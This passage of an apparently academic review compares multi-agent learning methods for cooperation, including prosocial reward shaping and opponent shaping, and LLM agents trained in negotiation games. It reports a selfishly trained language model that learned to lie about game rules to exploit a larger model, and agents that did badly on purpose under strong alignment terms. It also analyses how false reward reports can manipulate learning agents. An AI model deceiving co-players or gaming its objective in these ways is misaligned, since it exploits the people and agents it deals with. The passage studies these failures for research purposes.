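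With more than two players, the rule multiplies the agent's past advantages by the sum of all its co-players' current advantages. An agent that has done badly because of one greedy co-player therefore learns to harm the whole group, including co-players that treated it well. Guarding a patch avoids this problem because it mainly affects players who come near.

### Language models trained three ways

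*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tests both routes, and plain selfish training, on language models. The games last 10 rounds and have two players:

- The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs of the running example. The prompt does not name the game, and it calls the moves A and B, because the models have probably read about it.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. If their claims add up to more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its claim.
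- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each before making their claims, and see each other's hands afterwards.

The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families selfishly, with each model playing against itself. Some cooperated at first, presumably because of their earlier training, but all became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

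For the other comparisons, the researchers used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and eight training runs per method. In the first two games, the comparison agents were simple programs that always cooperated or always defected. Only Trust-and-Split included agents trained on summed rewards, because the researchers couldn't write a fixed program for a game with free conversation. The table shows the average payoff per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named in each row.

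| | Against selfishly trained | Against summed rewards | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishly trained | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

If one designer controls both agents, summed rewards work best. Giving all the coins to whoever values them more earns each player 50 on average, and agents trained on summed rewards earned 49.9. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6, partly because two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two runs averaged about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

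The ranking changes if two owners each choose a training method and care only about their own payoff. Choosing between selfish training and summed rewards is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because selfish training gives a higher payoff whichever method the other owner chooses. Choosing between selfish training and Advantage Alignment is a Stag Hunt, because each owner does best by matching the other's choice. If the other owner uses Advantage Alignment, an owner gets 41.6 by using it too and 30.0 by training selfishly. If the other owner trains selfishly, selfish training is only slightly better (27.5 compared with 26.2). On these averages, an owner does better with Advantage Alignment if the other owner has more than about a 10% chance of choosing it too.

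The agents trained on summed rewards scored lower against greedy agents than unconditional cooperators would. An unconditional cooperator, which claims all the coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand, would average 25 against a co-player that always claims everything. The trained agents scored 17.5, so they probably gave up coins in some rounds where they had the winning hand.

Results in the other games were similar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator, and lost to a constant defector mainly in the first round. In Split No-Comm, two Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, while two defectors got 82.5 each. When an Advantage Alignment agent played a defector, the agent got 82.0 and the defector got 86.5. When a constant cooperator played a defector, the cooperator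 got 68.3 and the defector got 141.7.

Advantage Alignment agents were less fair to co-players that never retaliated. In Split No-Comm, they got 134 while a constant cooperator got 102.7, and in Trust-and-Split they also got more than the summed-reward agents they played. One would expect this from the selfish part of their objective.

### Training against a fixed policy

An agent may do well against the greedy agents in a test and still have weaknesses that a new learner could find, so the researchers also froze some models and trained a selfish agent against each of them in Trust-and-Split.

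The selfish agent began to gain an advantage over GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, after about 50 training steps. It sometimes won by lying about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and its co-player held rock, it would insist that scissors beat rock and that it should get more of the coins. The larger model often accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a similar result. Both OpenAI models used low reasoning effort, and they might be harder to fool if they reasoned for longer.

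The selfish agent learned to cooperate when trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. This is good evidence that the frozen policy rewarded cooperation, because the selfish agent was free to search for ways to exploit it. The test did not include a frozen agent trained on summed rewards. But selfish agents already got 50.6 against summed-reward agents without training against them, so they would have had little reason to become more cooperative.

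### How much is due to the alignment term?

Unlike the selfish and summed-reward agents, the Advantage Alignment agents also trained against earlier versions of themselves. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers kept these opponents but removed the alignment term by setting β to zero. All the runs became greedy, so training against earlier versions was not enough by itself. It still helped in Split No-Comm, where Advantage Alignment without it also ended in greedy play.

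Training against earlier versions would probably not have protected the summed-reward agents. The summed reward is highest when the coins go to whoever values them more, even if that player was greedy in the last round. Punishing greed lowers the sum unless it makes the co-player behave better later, and a stored earlier version doesn't learn from punishment.

The strength β needed tuning, and the best values were 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three games. Agents became greedy if β was too low, and if it was too high, they could increase the alignment term by doing badly themselves, because harming a co-player after a bad outcome multiplies two negative numbers into a positive one. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3, with the settings used for Qwen, as all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

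### Investment under climate risk

Summed rewards can also fail when there is no outsider to exploit the agents. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) trained agents in InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years. Companies can spend money to reduce climate risk, which benefits all of them, and investors decide which companies to fund. The original settings created hardly any dilemma, so the researchers made this spending 70 times as effective.

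Duque and colleagues measured the combined final wealth of all companies and investors. Agents trained on summed rewards did well with up to two companies and two investors, but not in larger groups. Advantage Alignment agents still did well in groups of up to ten. In the larger groups, the summed-reward agents had a suitable goal but failed to learn how to achieve it. The researchers suspect that each agent had trouble telling how its own actions affected the total, which is the problem Peysakhovich and Lerer warned about.

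But the comparison also favoured Advantage Alignment because all its companies shared one network and all its investors shared another, while each PPO agent had its own. Each shared network could learn from the experience of all the agents using it, which helps more as the group grows.

The researchers also offer an explanation that makes the two routes harder to separate. If the agent's discounted past advantages average b, the alignment term includes a constant weight of βγb on the co-players' advantages. When that weight is 1, this part of the rule is the same as training on summed rewards. With exact advantages, b is zero. Early in training, however, the network that estimates returns lags behind the improving policy, so returns tend to exceed its estimates and b is positive. Advantage Alignment may therefore act partly like a prosocial reward at first and become more strictly reciprocal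 later.

A constant prosocial part in the alignment term can't explain why the language models cooperated. In those experiments, each advantage was calculated by comparing a game's return with the average return of the other games in its group, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. With b at zero, the term has no such part, yet most of the runs still learned to cooperate. The investment experiments did not test either kind of agent against greedy outsiders.

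## What each method must know about the other agents

Agents trained by Advantage Alignment can play against agents they did not train with, but their training uses the co-players' rewards. Such requirements limit which methods can be used when agents belong to different owners. Reward shaping does not always need access to other agents' rewards, and learning-awareness sometimes does.

What a method needs to know also depends on whether the agent is in training or deployed. During training, the program that adjusts the agent can use any information in the simulator. At deployment, the agent meets co-players its designer may not control, and a frozen policy needs only its usual inputs. LOLA, LIO and Reciprocators influence co-players by learning alongside them, so the table covers the case where these three methods keep learning after deployment.

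| Method | Co-players' rewards | Co-players' actions | Co-players' policies or parameters | Co-players' learning rule | Restarting co-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial reward | Training | No | No | No | No |
| Inequity aversion | Training | No | No | No | No |
| Social influence | No | Training | Training, in the first version | No | No |
| LOLA | Both | Both | Both, or a fitted model | Assumed | No |
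| M-FOS | Both, in the Coin Game | Both, in some versions | Both, in matrix games | No | Training |
| COALA-PG | No | Both | No | Training, in part | Training |
| DUOS | Training | Both | Training | No | Training |
| LIO | No | Both | Both | Both | No |
| Reciprocators | Both | Both | No | No | No |
| Advantage Alignment | Training | Both | No | Assumed | No |

"Both" means training and deployment. "Assumed" means the method relies on a guess about how co-players learn or choose their actions. After deployment, an agent still needs its co-players' rewards if it is prosocial and keeps learning, or if it was trained with those rewards as inputs, as M-FOS was. According to Lee and colleagues, M-FOS observes both players' policies in matrix games, and the game state and both players' rewards in the Coin Game.

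### Selfish agents that use their co-players' rewards

Social influence is a form of reward shaping that doesn't use anyone else's reward. The agent only has to predict how its co-players' actions depend on its own.

LOLA and Advantage Alignment leave the agent selfish but still use its co-players' rewards. A LOLA agent needs them to predict its co-player's next update. In Advantage Alignment, Duque and colleagues train a second value network on the co-player's rewards to estimate the co-player's advantages. The version for language models replaces this network by replaying each game several times with the same random seed and comparing the co-player's returns, which also requires knowing the co-player's rewards.

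LIO needs less information about rewards than LOLA. In the running example, a payment of m makes the co-player's gradient m − 1 − p. Raising m by 1 raises the gradient by 1, whatever the other terms are, so the payer can calculate the effect of a larger payment without knowing the co-player's payoffs. This holds for a co-player that follows a plain policy gradient, because payments are added to its reward. The payer still needs the co-player's parameters and learning rule, and a way to make payments.

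COALA-PG relies on trial and error and doesn't use its co-players' rewards or policies. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the agent doesn't need information about how they learn either.

### Practising on co-players that start afresh

Trial and error requires many learners to practice against. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a mixed pool, each COALA-PG agent trained for 3,000 iterations and met 128 co-players in each, three quarters of them naive. That is about 288,000 naive learners, each starting from one of ten fixed sets of parameters. Each learner played 3,200 rounds of the game, for a total of about 900 million rounds. Real trading partners would not agree to be reset that often, so the training has to take place in a simulator.

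The training program also needs information that the agent lacks. It applies COALA-PG's special credit rule only when the co-player is naive, so it needs a record of which co-players are naive. It also needs all the games in the batch from which a naive learner updates. If the learner also learned from games against other agents, the program would have only some of the games that shaped its updates.

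DUOS has a stricter requirement because the program must be able to reset the same co-player to the same starting point. New co-players of the same general kind would not be enough, because Lee and colleagues judge a change to the agent's policy by running four lifetimes from the same pair of starting policies and comparing each result with the average of the other three.

Zhou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an agent can reset its co-players in games where interests partly conflict. Their Reciprocators avoid this requirement by learning alongside their co-players during a single run, but they need to see every agent's rewards and actions and the full state of the game.

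Simulated practice still requires the designer to supply a reward for each simulated naive learner to learn from. If a real co-player's reward differs from that of its simulated counterpart, the agent may have learned to steer the wrong kind of learner.

The published experiments hardly test whether a method can handle a co-player whose payoffs it cannot work out from its own. DUOS, for instance, reads only its own payoff table at deployment, but in all four of its test games that table also determines the co-player's payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt are symmetric, and in Matching Pennies one player's gain is the other's loss. In its tournaments, DUOS did face co-players it had not trained with, including other learning-aware methods and a naive learner that learned faster than any in its training. It exploited that learner almost completely in the Prisoner's Dilemma,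 which shows only that it can handle a change in learning speed.

### When the information is available

A developer that trains all the agents can meet every requirement in the table without serious difficulty, because it has every policy and learning rule, and the simulator can report every reward. This is true even if the developer later releases the agents among agents it did not train. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes its training as centralised with respect to rewards, but each trained model acts only on its own observations.

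Trust-and-Split is an example with private values. During training, the program uses both players' payoffs, which depend on both hands, but at deployment a model sees its own hand and its co-player's message. Because the hands change every round, the model also trains on many combinations of values, unlike an agent trained on one fixed payoff table.

Access to other agents' parameters and payoffs is much less plausible when separate owners train their agents together. A company may let others see its agent's actions, but the agent's parameters are valuable, and revealing its true payoffs could weaken the company's position in a negotiation. Meulemans and colleagues point out that centralised training is impossible if agents have to be developed separately. Xiang and colleagues add that deployed agents will meet people and AI systems from outside their training group, whose goals they can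 only infer from observation.

Agents sometimes know each other's payoffs but not each other's policies. Two firms bidding for a contract at a posted price, for example, may know roughly what each would gain from it. LOLA with opponent modelling could then be feasible, even though neither firm would let the other read its agent's parameters. In other settings, a trusted intermediary such as a marketplace operator could calculate a shaped reward without revealing any participant's rewards to the others, but it would need participants to report their rewards accurately.

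### What it costs to estimate the missing information

An agent that cannot see a co-player's policy can estimate it by fitting a model to the co-player's actions. Using a fitted model removed most of LOLA's benefit in Foerster and colleagues' Coin Game experiments, but it reduced performance only slightly in Zhao and colleagues' later work with POLA.

Lee and colleagues' tournament included two versions of M-FOS. One received its co-player's policy, and the other received its own policy and the moves in the last match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first averaged 1.91 per round and the second 1.73. Most of the gap came from games against the naive learner, where they earned 3.88 and 3.13. In Matching Pennies, the version with less information did slightly better. The researchers also had no published result to check the second version against, so it is uncertain how much M-FOS loses without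 access to its co-player's policy.

A learning rule is harder to infer than a policy. Zhou and colleagues note that modern agents often learn from randomly chosen past games, use optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each parameter, and add terms to their objective that limit policy changes or encourage exploration. Someone watching the agent play would have trouble working all of this out, and LOLA's assumption of a single plain gradient step would describe it poorly.

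Xiang and colleagues compared agents that see their co-players' rewards with agents that don't. In Cleanup, agents with SVO targets, which used every co-player's reward at every step, did much better than social-influence agents. The social-influence agents did only a little better than selfish agents, and about as well as agents rewarded for reaching situations they predicted badly. In Harvest, most of the methods differed little.

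That comparison does not isolate the value of reward information, because the two kinds of agent also had different goals. Training also lasted at most a million steps, and agents got influence rewards only for co-players they could see. Mohamed and colleagues' experiments are a better test because they kept the goal the same and replaced true rewards with estimates. Using estimates did not lower total reward in Clean Up, but it did in Commons Harvest. The method also relied on the game rewarding all agents for the same events.

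Watching a co-player's choices can reveal its goals without this assumption, but some ambiguity remains however long the agent watches. The potential-based rewards described by Ng and colleagues don't change a co-player's best policy, so an agent comparing reward traces could infer the wrong trace even from perfectly observed behaviour. Multiplying all of a selfish co-player's rewards by 10 also leaves its best policy unchanged, so its choices can show which outcomes it prefers but not how its rewards compare with the agent's.

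### Whose points are bigger?

Even accurately reported rewards need a common unit before an agent can add them up or compare them. A prosocial agent's weight a means little without one. In the running example, suppose the program multiplies the co-player's rewards by s and leaves the agent's rewards unchanged. Cooperating with a cooperator is then better for the agent if

a > 2/(2 + 3s),

and cooperating with a defector is better if

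a > 1/(1 + 4s).

With s = 1, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2, as before. With s = 10, they fall to 0.0625 and about 0.024, so cooperation becomes dominant at a weight of 0.0625 instead of 0.4. With s = 0.1, they rise to about 0.87 and 0.71.

A mismatch in reward units can make two agents with the same a behave in opposite ways. Suppose both have a = 0.5, which is meant to weigh an agent's own rewards and its co-player's equally, but the program records the first agent's rewards in points and the second's in tens of points. The first agent then counts its co-player's rewards at a tenth of their proper size and always defects. The second counts its co-player's rewards as ten times too large relative to its own and always cooperates. The first agent gets 5 points and the second gets 0.

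Methods that compare rewards can also fail when agents' rewards are on different scales. Suppose an inequity-averse agent receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while its co-player's rewards are multiplied by 10, to 30 and 10. The agent's envy penalty is then 27α for mutual cooperation and 9α for mutual defection, so it prefers mutual defection if α is above 1/9. Rescaling each agent's trace to its own range, as Demir and colleagues do, would prevent this.

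Reciprocators have a similar problem because they subtract one player's influence from the other's. If both players start by cooperating half the time, a round of mutual cooperation normally leaves the balance at zero, because each has done the other a favour of 1.5. If the co-player's rewards are multiplied by 10, the Reciprocator's favour counts as 15 and the balance becomes 1.5 − 15 = −13.5. The bonus then rewards the Reciprocator for harming a co-player that has just cooperated. After mutual defection, the balance becomes −2 + 20 = 18, so the bonus rewards it for helping a co-player that has just defected.

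In Advantage Alignment, the co-player's rewards enter through its advantage A²ₜ, which is multiplied by the strength parameter β. Multiplying those rewards by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. For the generous move in the earlier example, the credit changes from 5.48 to 63.8 after a good round and from −7.48 to −65.8 after a bad one. The signs stay the same, but the agent's own loss of 1 point now hardly matters. Too large a β can also lead agents to do badly on purpose, as happened in the language-model experiments.

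Rescaling both players' rewards together also changes the balance between the selfish part of the credit and the alignment term. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the selfish part grows tenfold and the alignment term a hundredfold, because the alignment term multiplies two advantages. A value of β tuned for a game with payoffs of up to 5 may therefore be far too large for a game with payoffs in the hundreds. A weighted average of rewards avoids this problem because both of its parts grow by the same factor.

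The theory behind Advantage Alignment accounts for reward scale through β, which describes how strongly the co-player's choices respond to its rewards. If the program records those rewards as numbers ten times larger and the co-player behaves as before, the correct β is a tenth as large, so the product of β and the rewards is unchanged. Keeping this product correct requires estimating β from the co-player's behaviour, but researchers usually tune β for good results instead.

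Programs can also divide each player's advantages by their typical size, so that a uniform change of units has no effect. This treats typical gains and losses as equally important for every player, which may not be what the designer wants if one player stands to lose its livelihood and the other a small commission.

Reward units matter for LOLA only because they affect how fast the co-player learns. If the co-player takes plain gradient steps, rewards ten times larger produce steps ten times larger, and LOLA correctly predicts more influence. In the earlier repeated game, the step size above which LOLA starts to reciprocate would fall from about 0.054 to 0.0054. But many optimisers keep their steps about the same size when all rewards are multiplied by a constant. If the co-player uses one of these, LOLA would predict ten times as much change as it gets.

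COALA-PG agents pursue only their own reward, so their objective includes no exchange rate between agents' rewards. At deployment, DUOS divides its rewards by the largest payoff in its own table, so multiplying all its payoffs by 10 leaves its updates unchanged.

### Reasons to misreport rewards

In the experiments on these methods, the game program supplies the rewards, so agents cannot lie about them. If the agents had separate owners, those owners could misreport the rewards, and the formulas would sometimes give them an incentive to do so.

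The simplest way for a co-player to lie is to exaggerate its rewards. A prosocial agent with a = 0.1 would normally defect in the running example, but if its co-player reports rewards more than six times their true size, cooperation becomes dominant for the agent. The co-player can then defect and get 5 instead of 1, while the agent gets 0.

Rescaling every player's reports to the same range prevents this lie but not all others. Suppose the agent has a = 0.18 and its co-player always defects. With honest reports, defecting is worth 1 to the agent and cooperating is worth 0.9. If the co-player falsely reports 0 for mutual defection, defecting is worth only 0.82, so the agent cooperates and is exploited. The highest and lowest reported rewards are still 5 and 0, so rescaling leaves the false report unchanged.

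Advantage Alignment gives an exploiter less reason to exaggerate its rewards, because after a bad round a larger reported reward gives the agent a stronger incentive to retaliate. But a co-player could instead reverse the sign of the rewards it reports. The generous move normally gets a credit of −7.48 after a bad round. If the co-player reports a loss of 4 instead of a gain of 4, the credit becomes −1 + 1.62 × 4 = 5.48, the same as after a good round with honest reports. The agent then learns to be generous because the false report makes the generous move appear to hurt the co-player. This lie would backfire on a co-player that treated the agent well, since the agent would learn to harm it.

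A policy trained in a simulator and then frozen is immune to false reward reports because it no longer receives any, but it can still be misled in other ways. In Trust-and-Split, for example, a player can lie about its hand to get more coins. The game reveals both hands before the next round, so the co-player can find out and retaliate. If hands stayed secret, the co-player would find it much harder to tell a greedy player from one that really valued the coins more.

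## Why published comparisons are hard to read, and what a fair one needs

Unequal information is one reason a published ranking of these methods can mislead. Papers also differ in whose payoff they measure, which co-players they test against, how much training each agent gets, and which version of a game they use. Any of these differences can change the ranking.

### Whose payoff counts

Zhou and colleagues tested their Reciprocators against four other kinds of agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. One of the four, M-MAML, learns starting parameters that lead to good results for itself as both players update. Each column of the table shows one kind of agent's average payoff against the co-player named in each row.

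| | Reciprocator | Naive | LOLA | M-MAML | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.08 | −1.13 | −0.98 |
| Against a naive learner | −1.03 | −1.98 | −1.30 | −1.25 | −0.65 |
| Against LOLA | −1.05 | −1.52 | −1.09 | −1.15 | −1.02 |
| Against M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.17 | −0.81 |
| Against M-FOS | −1.06 | −1.88 | −1.02 | −1.56 | −1.01 |

Against the naive learner, M-FOS earned −0.65 and the learner −1.88, for a total of −2.53. A Reciprocator earned −1.03 and the learner −1.06, for a total of −2.09. M-FOS therefore earned more for itself, but the Reciprocator had the better total. The same is true on average across all co-players of other kinds. M-FOS earned −0.87 and the Reciprocator −1.05, while the totals per pair were about −2.25 with M-FOS and about −2.11 with the Reciprocator. The better choice depends on whether one cares only about one's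 own agent, which favors M-FOS, or about both players, which favors the Reciprocator.

Adding up both players' payoffs can mislead too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that Lee and colleagues ran, the naive learner came eighth out of nine on its own payoff. Ranked by both players' total, it would have come first, with 4.67 per round, ahead of DUOS with 4.03. Several of its co-players exploited it, and a round in which one player defects and the other cooperates yields 5 points in total, more than most pairs of shaping agents managed. The averages also leave out games between copies of the same agent, so mutual defection between two naive learners does not lower their score.

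How heavily the total penalizes exploitation depends on the payoffs. In the running example, exploitation yields a total of 5 points, three quarters of the way from mutual defection (2) to mutual cooperation (6). With the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used, it yields −3, halfway from mutual defection (−4) to mutual cooperation (−2).

Another possible measure is whether the co-player does better than it would with a naive learner as its partner. In the round robin, a naive learner did slightly better with M-FOS (−1.88) than with another naive learner (−1.98). But Khan and colleagues report −2.3 for a naive learner facing M-FOS, and Lee and colleagues got about −2.17 when they checked their copy of M-FOS against the original paper. Both scores are worse than mutual defection, so the papers disagree even on whether M-FOS harms a naive learner. Khan and colleagues' agents learned from sampled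 play instead of exact gradients, which may explain part of the difference.

### Which co-players an agent meets

The next table shows what four strategies earn per round in the running example, ignoring the first few rounds. Agents trained on summed rewards learn to always cooperate in this game. The strategy k = 1 is tit-for-tat, and k = 0.5 is the extortion strategy from the LOLA example. The naive learner is the memoryless one from that example after it has finished learning. Each cell gives the strategy's own payoff first and its co-player's second.

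| | Against a copy | Against a defector | Against a naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| k = 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| k = 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 1.5 |

Against a copy, always cooperating and k = 1 tie for first. Against a defector, always cooperating is the only strategy that does worse than the rest. Against a naive learner, k = 0.5 earns the most for itself, while k = 1 produces the highest total.

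If we average the columns, the ranking depends on how common each co-player is. With equal weights, k = 1 comes first with 2.33 and k = 0.5 second with 2, but k = 0.5 scores higher than k = 1 if naive learners are more than twice as common as copies. Suppose the test also includes an extortioner, a co-player that uses k = 0.5. Always cooperating earns 1.5 against it and the other three strategies earn 1, although always cooperating did worst against defectors.

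Something similar happened in Chicken. When Lee and colleagues first scored the methods, without Shaper, DUOS came first with 1.81 per round and Reciprocators came third with 1.70. After they added Shaper as an opponent, without changing either method, Reciprocators came first with 1.56 and DUOS came third with 1.52. Shaper rarely gives way in this game. DUOS doesn't give way to it either, so the two mostly crash and DUOS earns 0.07. A Reciprocator gives way to Shaper more often and earns 0.82.

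The way scores are combined can make this worse. Lee and colleagues rescale each game so that the lowest-scoring entrant gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then average across the games. When Shaper joined, the naive learner's score in Chicken fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its rescaled score rose from 0.20 to 0.87.

Many experiments with prosocial rewards train every agent the same way, so their results cover only the first column of the four-strategy table. This is the right test for a designer who controls all the agents, but it can't show that a single greedy outsider would earn 5 points a round against an agent that always cooperates.

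Tests against copies also vary in strictness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, each trained agent met only agents from the training run with the same number, so an Advantage Alignment agent playing its own kind was playing itself. The two copies could rely on shared habits, such as a way of phrasing offers. The DUOS score against its own kind is stronger evidence because it includes agents from different training runs, and those pairs learned to cooperate in much the same way as exact copies.

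Results can also be very different when methods play each other. Khan and colleagues included the Good Shepherd, a shaping method with no memory of earlier games, in IPD in the Matrix. With a naive learner, it earned about 16 points per game and the learner 24. Two Good Shepherd agents earned nothing, presumably because they never reached an interaction that gave points. When the Good Shepherd played Shaper, it earned 20 and Shaper 29, more than Shaper earned with any other partner. When paired with copies of themselves, Shaper and M-FOS each earned about 16, but with each other Shaper earned only 7 and M-FOS only 5, close to the 5.6 that two naive learners get.

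### How much practice each agent gets

An agent can practise before it meets its test co-player and keep learning during the test, but comparisons often count only one of the two.

Zhou and colleagues plot Reciprocators and M-FOS on the same Coin Game charts but with different scales. One unit is a single game for a Reciprocator and a meta-episode of 16 games for M-FOS, so a reader who misses this would underestimate the number of games M-FOS played by a factor of 16. M-FOS had also trained beforehand, which gives it a head start over a beginner that hasn't yet learned to collect coins.

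Khan and colleagues used a control that helps separate the effect of shaping from that of a head start in training. They trained two naive learners together until they were competent, then froze one and paired it with a beginner. In the Coin Game, the frozen agent earned 0.70 per game and the beginner −0.3. Shaper earned 4.63 and its co-player −3.35, so ordinary competence explains little of Shaper's lead. The control is imperfect because Shaper may simply reach coins faster than the frozen agent.

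In Lee and colleagues' tournament, this problem helped Reciprocators in some games and hurt them in another. In the games with a payoff table, they played 2,048 unscored practice matches for each update, or roughly 100,000 for 50 scored matches. DUOS could learn only from the scored matches, though it had already trained at length before the tournament. In the Coin Game, each pairing lasted 16 games, but in the original experiments a Reciprocator's influence appeared only after about 25. Reciprocators came last in the Coin Game, and Lee and colleagues flag the result because the pairings were so short.

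In the comparison between versions of DUOS and M-FOS trained for self-play, each method had far more training than the other in one of the two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS trained on 256,000 lifetimes and M-FOS on about 2.8 million. In the Coin Game, DUOS trained on 243,200 and M-FOS on about 900. It is therefore hard to say how much of either result comes from the method rather than the amount of training.

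### Different games with the same name

The Coin Game is a common benchmark, but papers use different versions of it. If an agent loses P points whenever the other takes its coin, and a share x of the coins goes to the agent of the matching colour, the two agents together earn

1 − P(1 − x)

points per coin. When 80% of coins go to the right agent, this is 0.6 with a penalty of 2 and 0.4 with a penalty of 3. Taking coins regardless of colour gives 0 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The same behaviour therefore gets different scores.

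The penalty P also changes how much prosociality an agent needs to cooperate. Suppose an agent gives its co-player's reward the weight a and its own reward the weight 1 − a. Taking the other's coin is then worth (1 − a) − aP to it, if nothing else about the coin matters. With a penalty of 2, the agent leaves the coin alone if a is above 1/3, and with a penalty of 3 if a is above 1/4. An agent with a = 0.3 would therefore defect when the penalty is 2 and cooperate when it is 3.

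Readers can't always tell which version of the game produced a result. Duque and colleagues give the penalty as 3, but in the scores they submitted for review, two constant defectors average 0, which fits a penalty of 2. Some versions have one coin on the board at a time, and others have one of each colour. With two coins, an agent that leaves its co-player's coin alone can go after its own, so it gives up less by cooperating.

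Khan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the board often shows what has just happened. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, for example, one agent has probably just gone for the other's coin. An agent can therefore punish defection without remembering anything. The Good Shepherd, which had no memory, earned 5.44 in the Coin Game, more than Shaper's 4.63. A high score in the Coin Game is thus weak evidence that a method can reciprocate over long stretches of play.

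Cleanup has changed even more. Hughes and colleagues' game has five players, while CleanUp-lite has two on a much smaller map. The number of players alone can determine whether there is a dilemma. Suppose a player gives up one apple to clean, and the cleaning makes three more grow, which all players share equally. The cleaner's share is 1.5 apples with two players, so it gains by cleaning, but only 0.6 with five, so it loses. Real versions are more complicated, but success in the small game doesn't show that a method would solve the large one.

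Even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same pair of methods can behave differently in different papers. In Zhou and colleagues' round robin, a Reciprocator and a naive learner cooperated almost fully. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the Reciprocator earned 1.08 per round and the naive learner 1.93, when mutual cooperation was worth 3. The two studies used different payoffs and match lengths, and their naive learners learned at different speeds.

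### Which methods take part

Most papers compare a new method mainly with others from its own route. Zhou and colleagues chose baselines that shape co-players during simultaneous learning without modifying the game. This excluded LIO, which needs a way to make payments, and they also left out prosocial and inequity-averse agents. They omitted Meta-MAPG and LOLA-DiCE from the Coin Game because earlier work had found that neither achieved much there. Khan and colleagues object to reward shaping in principle and include no reward-shaping baseline. The tournament with DUOS includes Reciprocators but no agent trained simply on a weighted sum of rewards.

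The reward-shaping papers have the same problem, since most compare prosocial agents with selfish ones or with agents that have some other intrinsic reward. The few exceptions include Yang and colleagues' comparison of LIO with inequity-averse agents and the tests of Advantage Alignment against summed rewards.

Practical problems also keep methods out of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues ran a full round robin only in the Prisoner's Dilemma with exact payoffs. In the harder games, a Reciprocator's learning rule breaks LOLA's assumptions, and training M-FOS against Reciprocators would have taken too much computing time.

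Lee and colleagues checked each baseline against its own paper before including it in the tournament, which is good practice and uncommon in this literature. Advantage Alignment failed in all six test runs. Its Prisoner's Dilemma experiment had no released code, so the copy may have lacked a necessary detail. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. Lee and colleagues excluded both methods. This avoids comparing DUOS with a broken copy, but it also means the tournament doesn't show how DUOS compares with two of its closest rivals.

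The same checks showed that a method's name can refer to more than one algorithm. Reciprocators shaped a naive learner in all eight runs with the released code, but in none of eight with the paper's formula. The choice of variant also matters. The ranking that DUOS won left out the version of M-FOS trained partly in self-play, which cooperated with itself better than DUOS did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

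Simple baselines are also worth including. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested an untrained model prompted to reciprocate. The model played something like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the two negotiation games. Without this baseline, readers could not tell which results required training.

### Tuning as a hidden objective

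Nearly every method requires the researcher to choose a setting, such as a prosocial weight, the strength β of Advantage Alignment or the share of naive learners in a training pool. If the researcher chooses the setting that gives the highest total reward, the method partly reflects the researcher's concern for the total, whatever the agent's own reward is.

In reward shaping, it is usually obvious that the researcher is selecting for cooperation, as in Willis and colleagues' search for a game's self-interest level. This selection is easier to overlook when the agents are selfish. Suppose a researcher trains several learning-aware agents, each with a different mix of co-players and only on its own reward, and some learn k = 1 while others learn k = 0.5. When paired with a naive learner, a k = 0.5 agent earns more for itself, but a k = 1 agent produces a higher total reward, 6 instead of 5.5.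 A researcher who keeps the mix that leads to the most cooperation will publish k = 1 as the result of selfish training.

Choosing settings in self-play has the same effect, even if the researcher looks only at the agent's own reward. When two copies play a symmetric game, each gets half of the total reward on average, so the setting that is best for one is best for the pair. Duque and colleagues did something like this when they kept the highest-scoring version of each agent in the negotiation game.

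Reporting only the best of several training runs adds a different bias, because it favors methods whose results are less reliable. If scores vary between runs according to a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Two methods that both average 1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, would then have average best scores of about 1.15 and 1.62. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of an earlier contest when they reported the best of ten runs in Commons Harvest, but someone who can train only once needs to know the average score and how often training fails.

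### Crossing the two routes

A fairer experiment would vary the reward and the learning rule separately. In the running example, the four strategies from the earlier table fit the four combinations:

| | Naive training | Learning-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish reward | Always defect | k = 0.5 |
| Summed rewards | Always cooperate | k = 1 |

The learning-aware agents in this table choose the value of k that gives them the most reward once a naive learner has adapted to it. A selfish agent chooses k = 0.5, which earns it 4. An agent that values the total reward chooses k = 1, which brings the total to 6.

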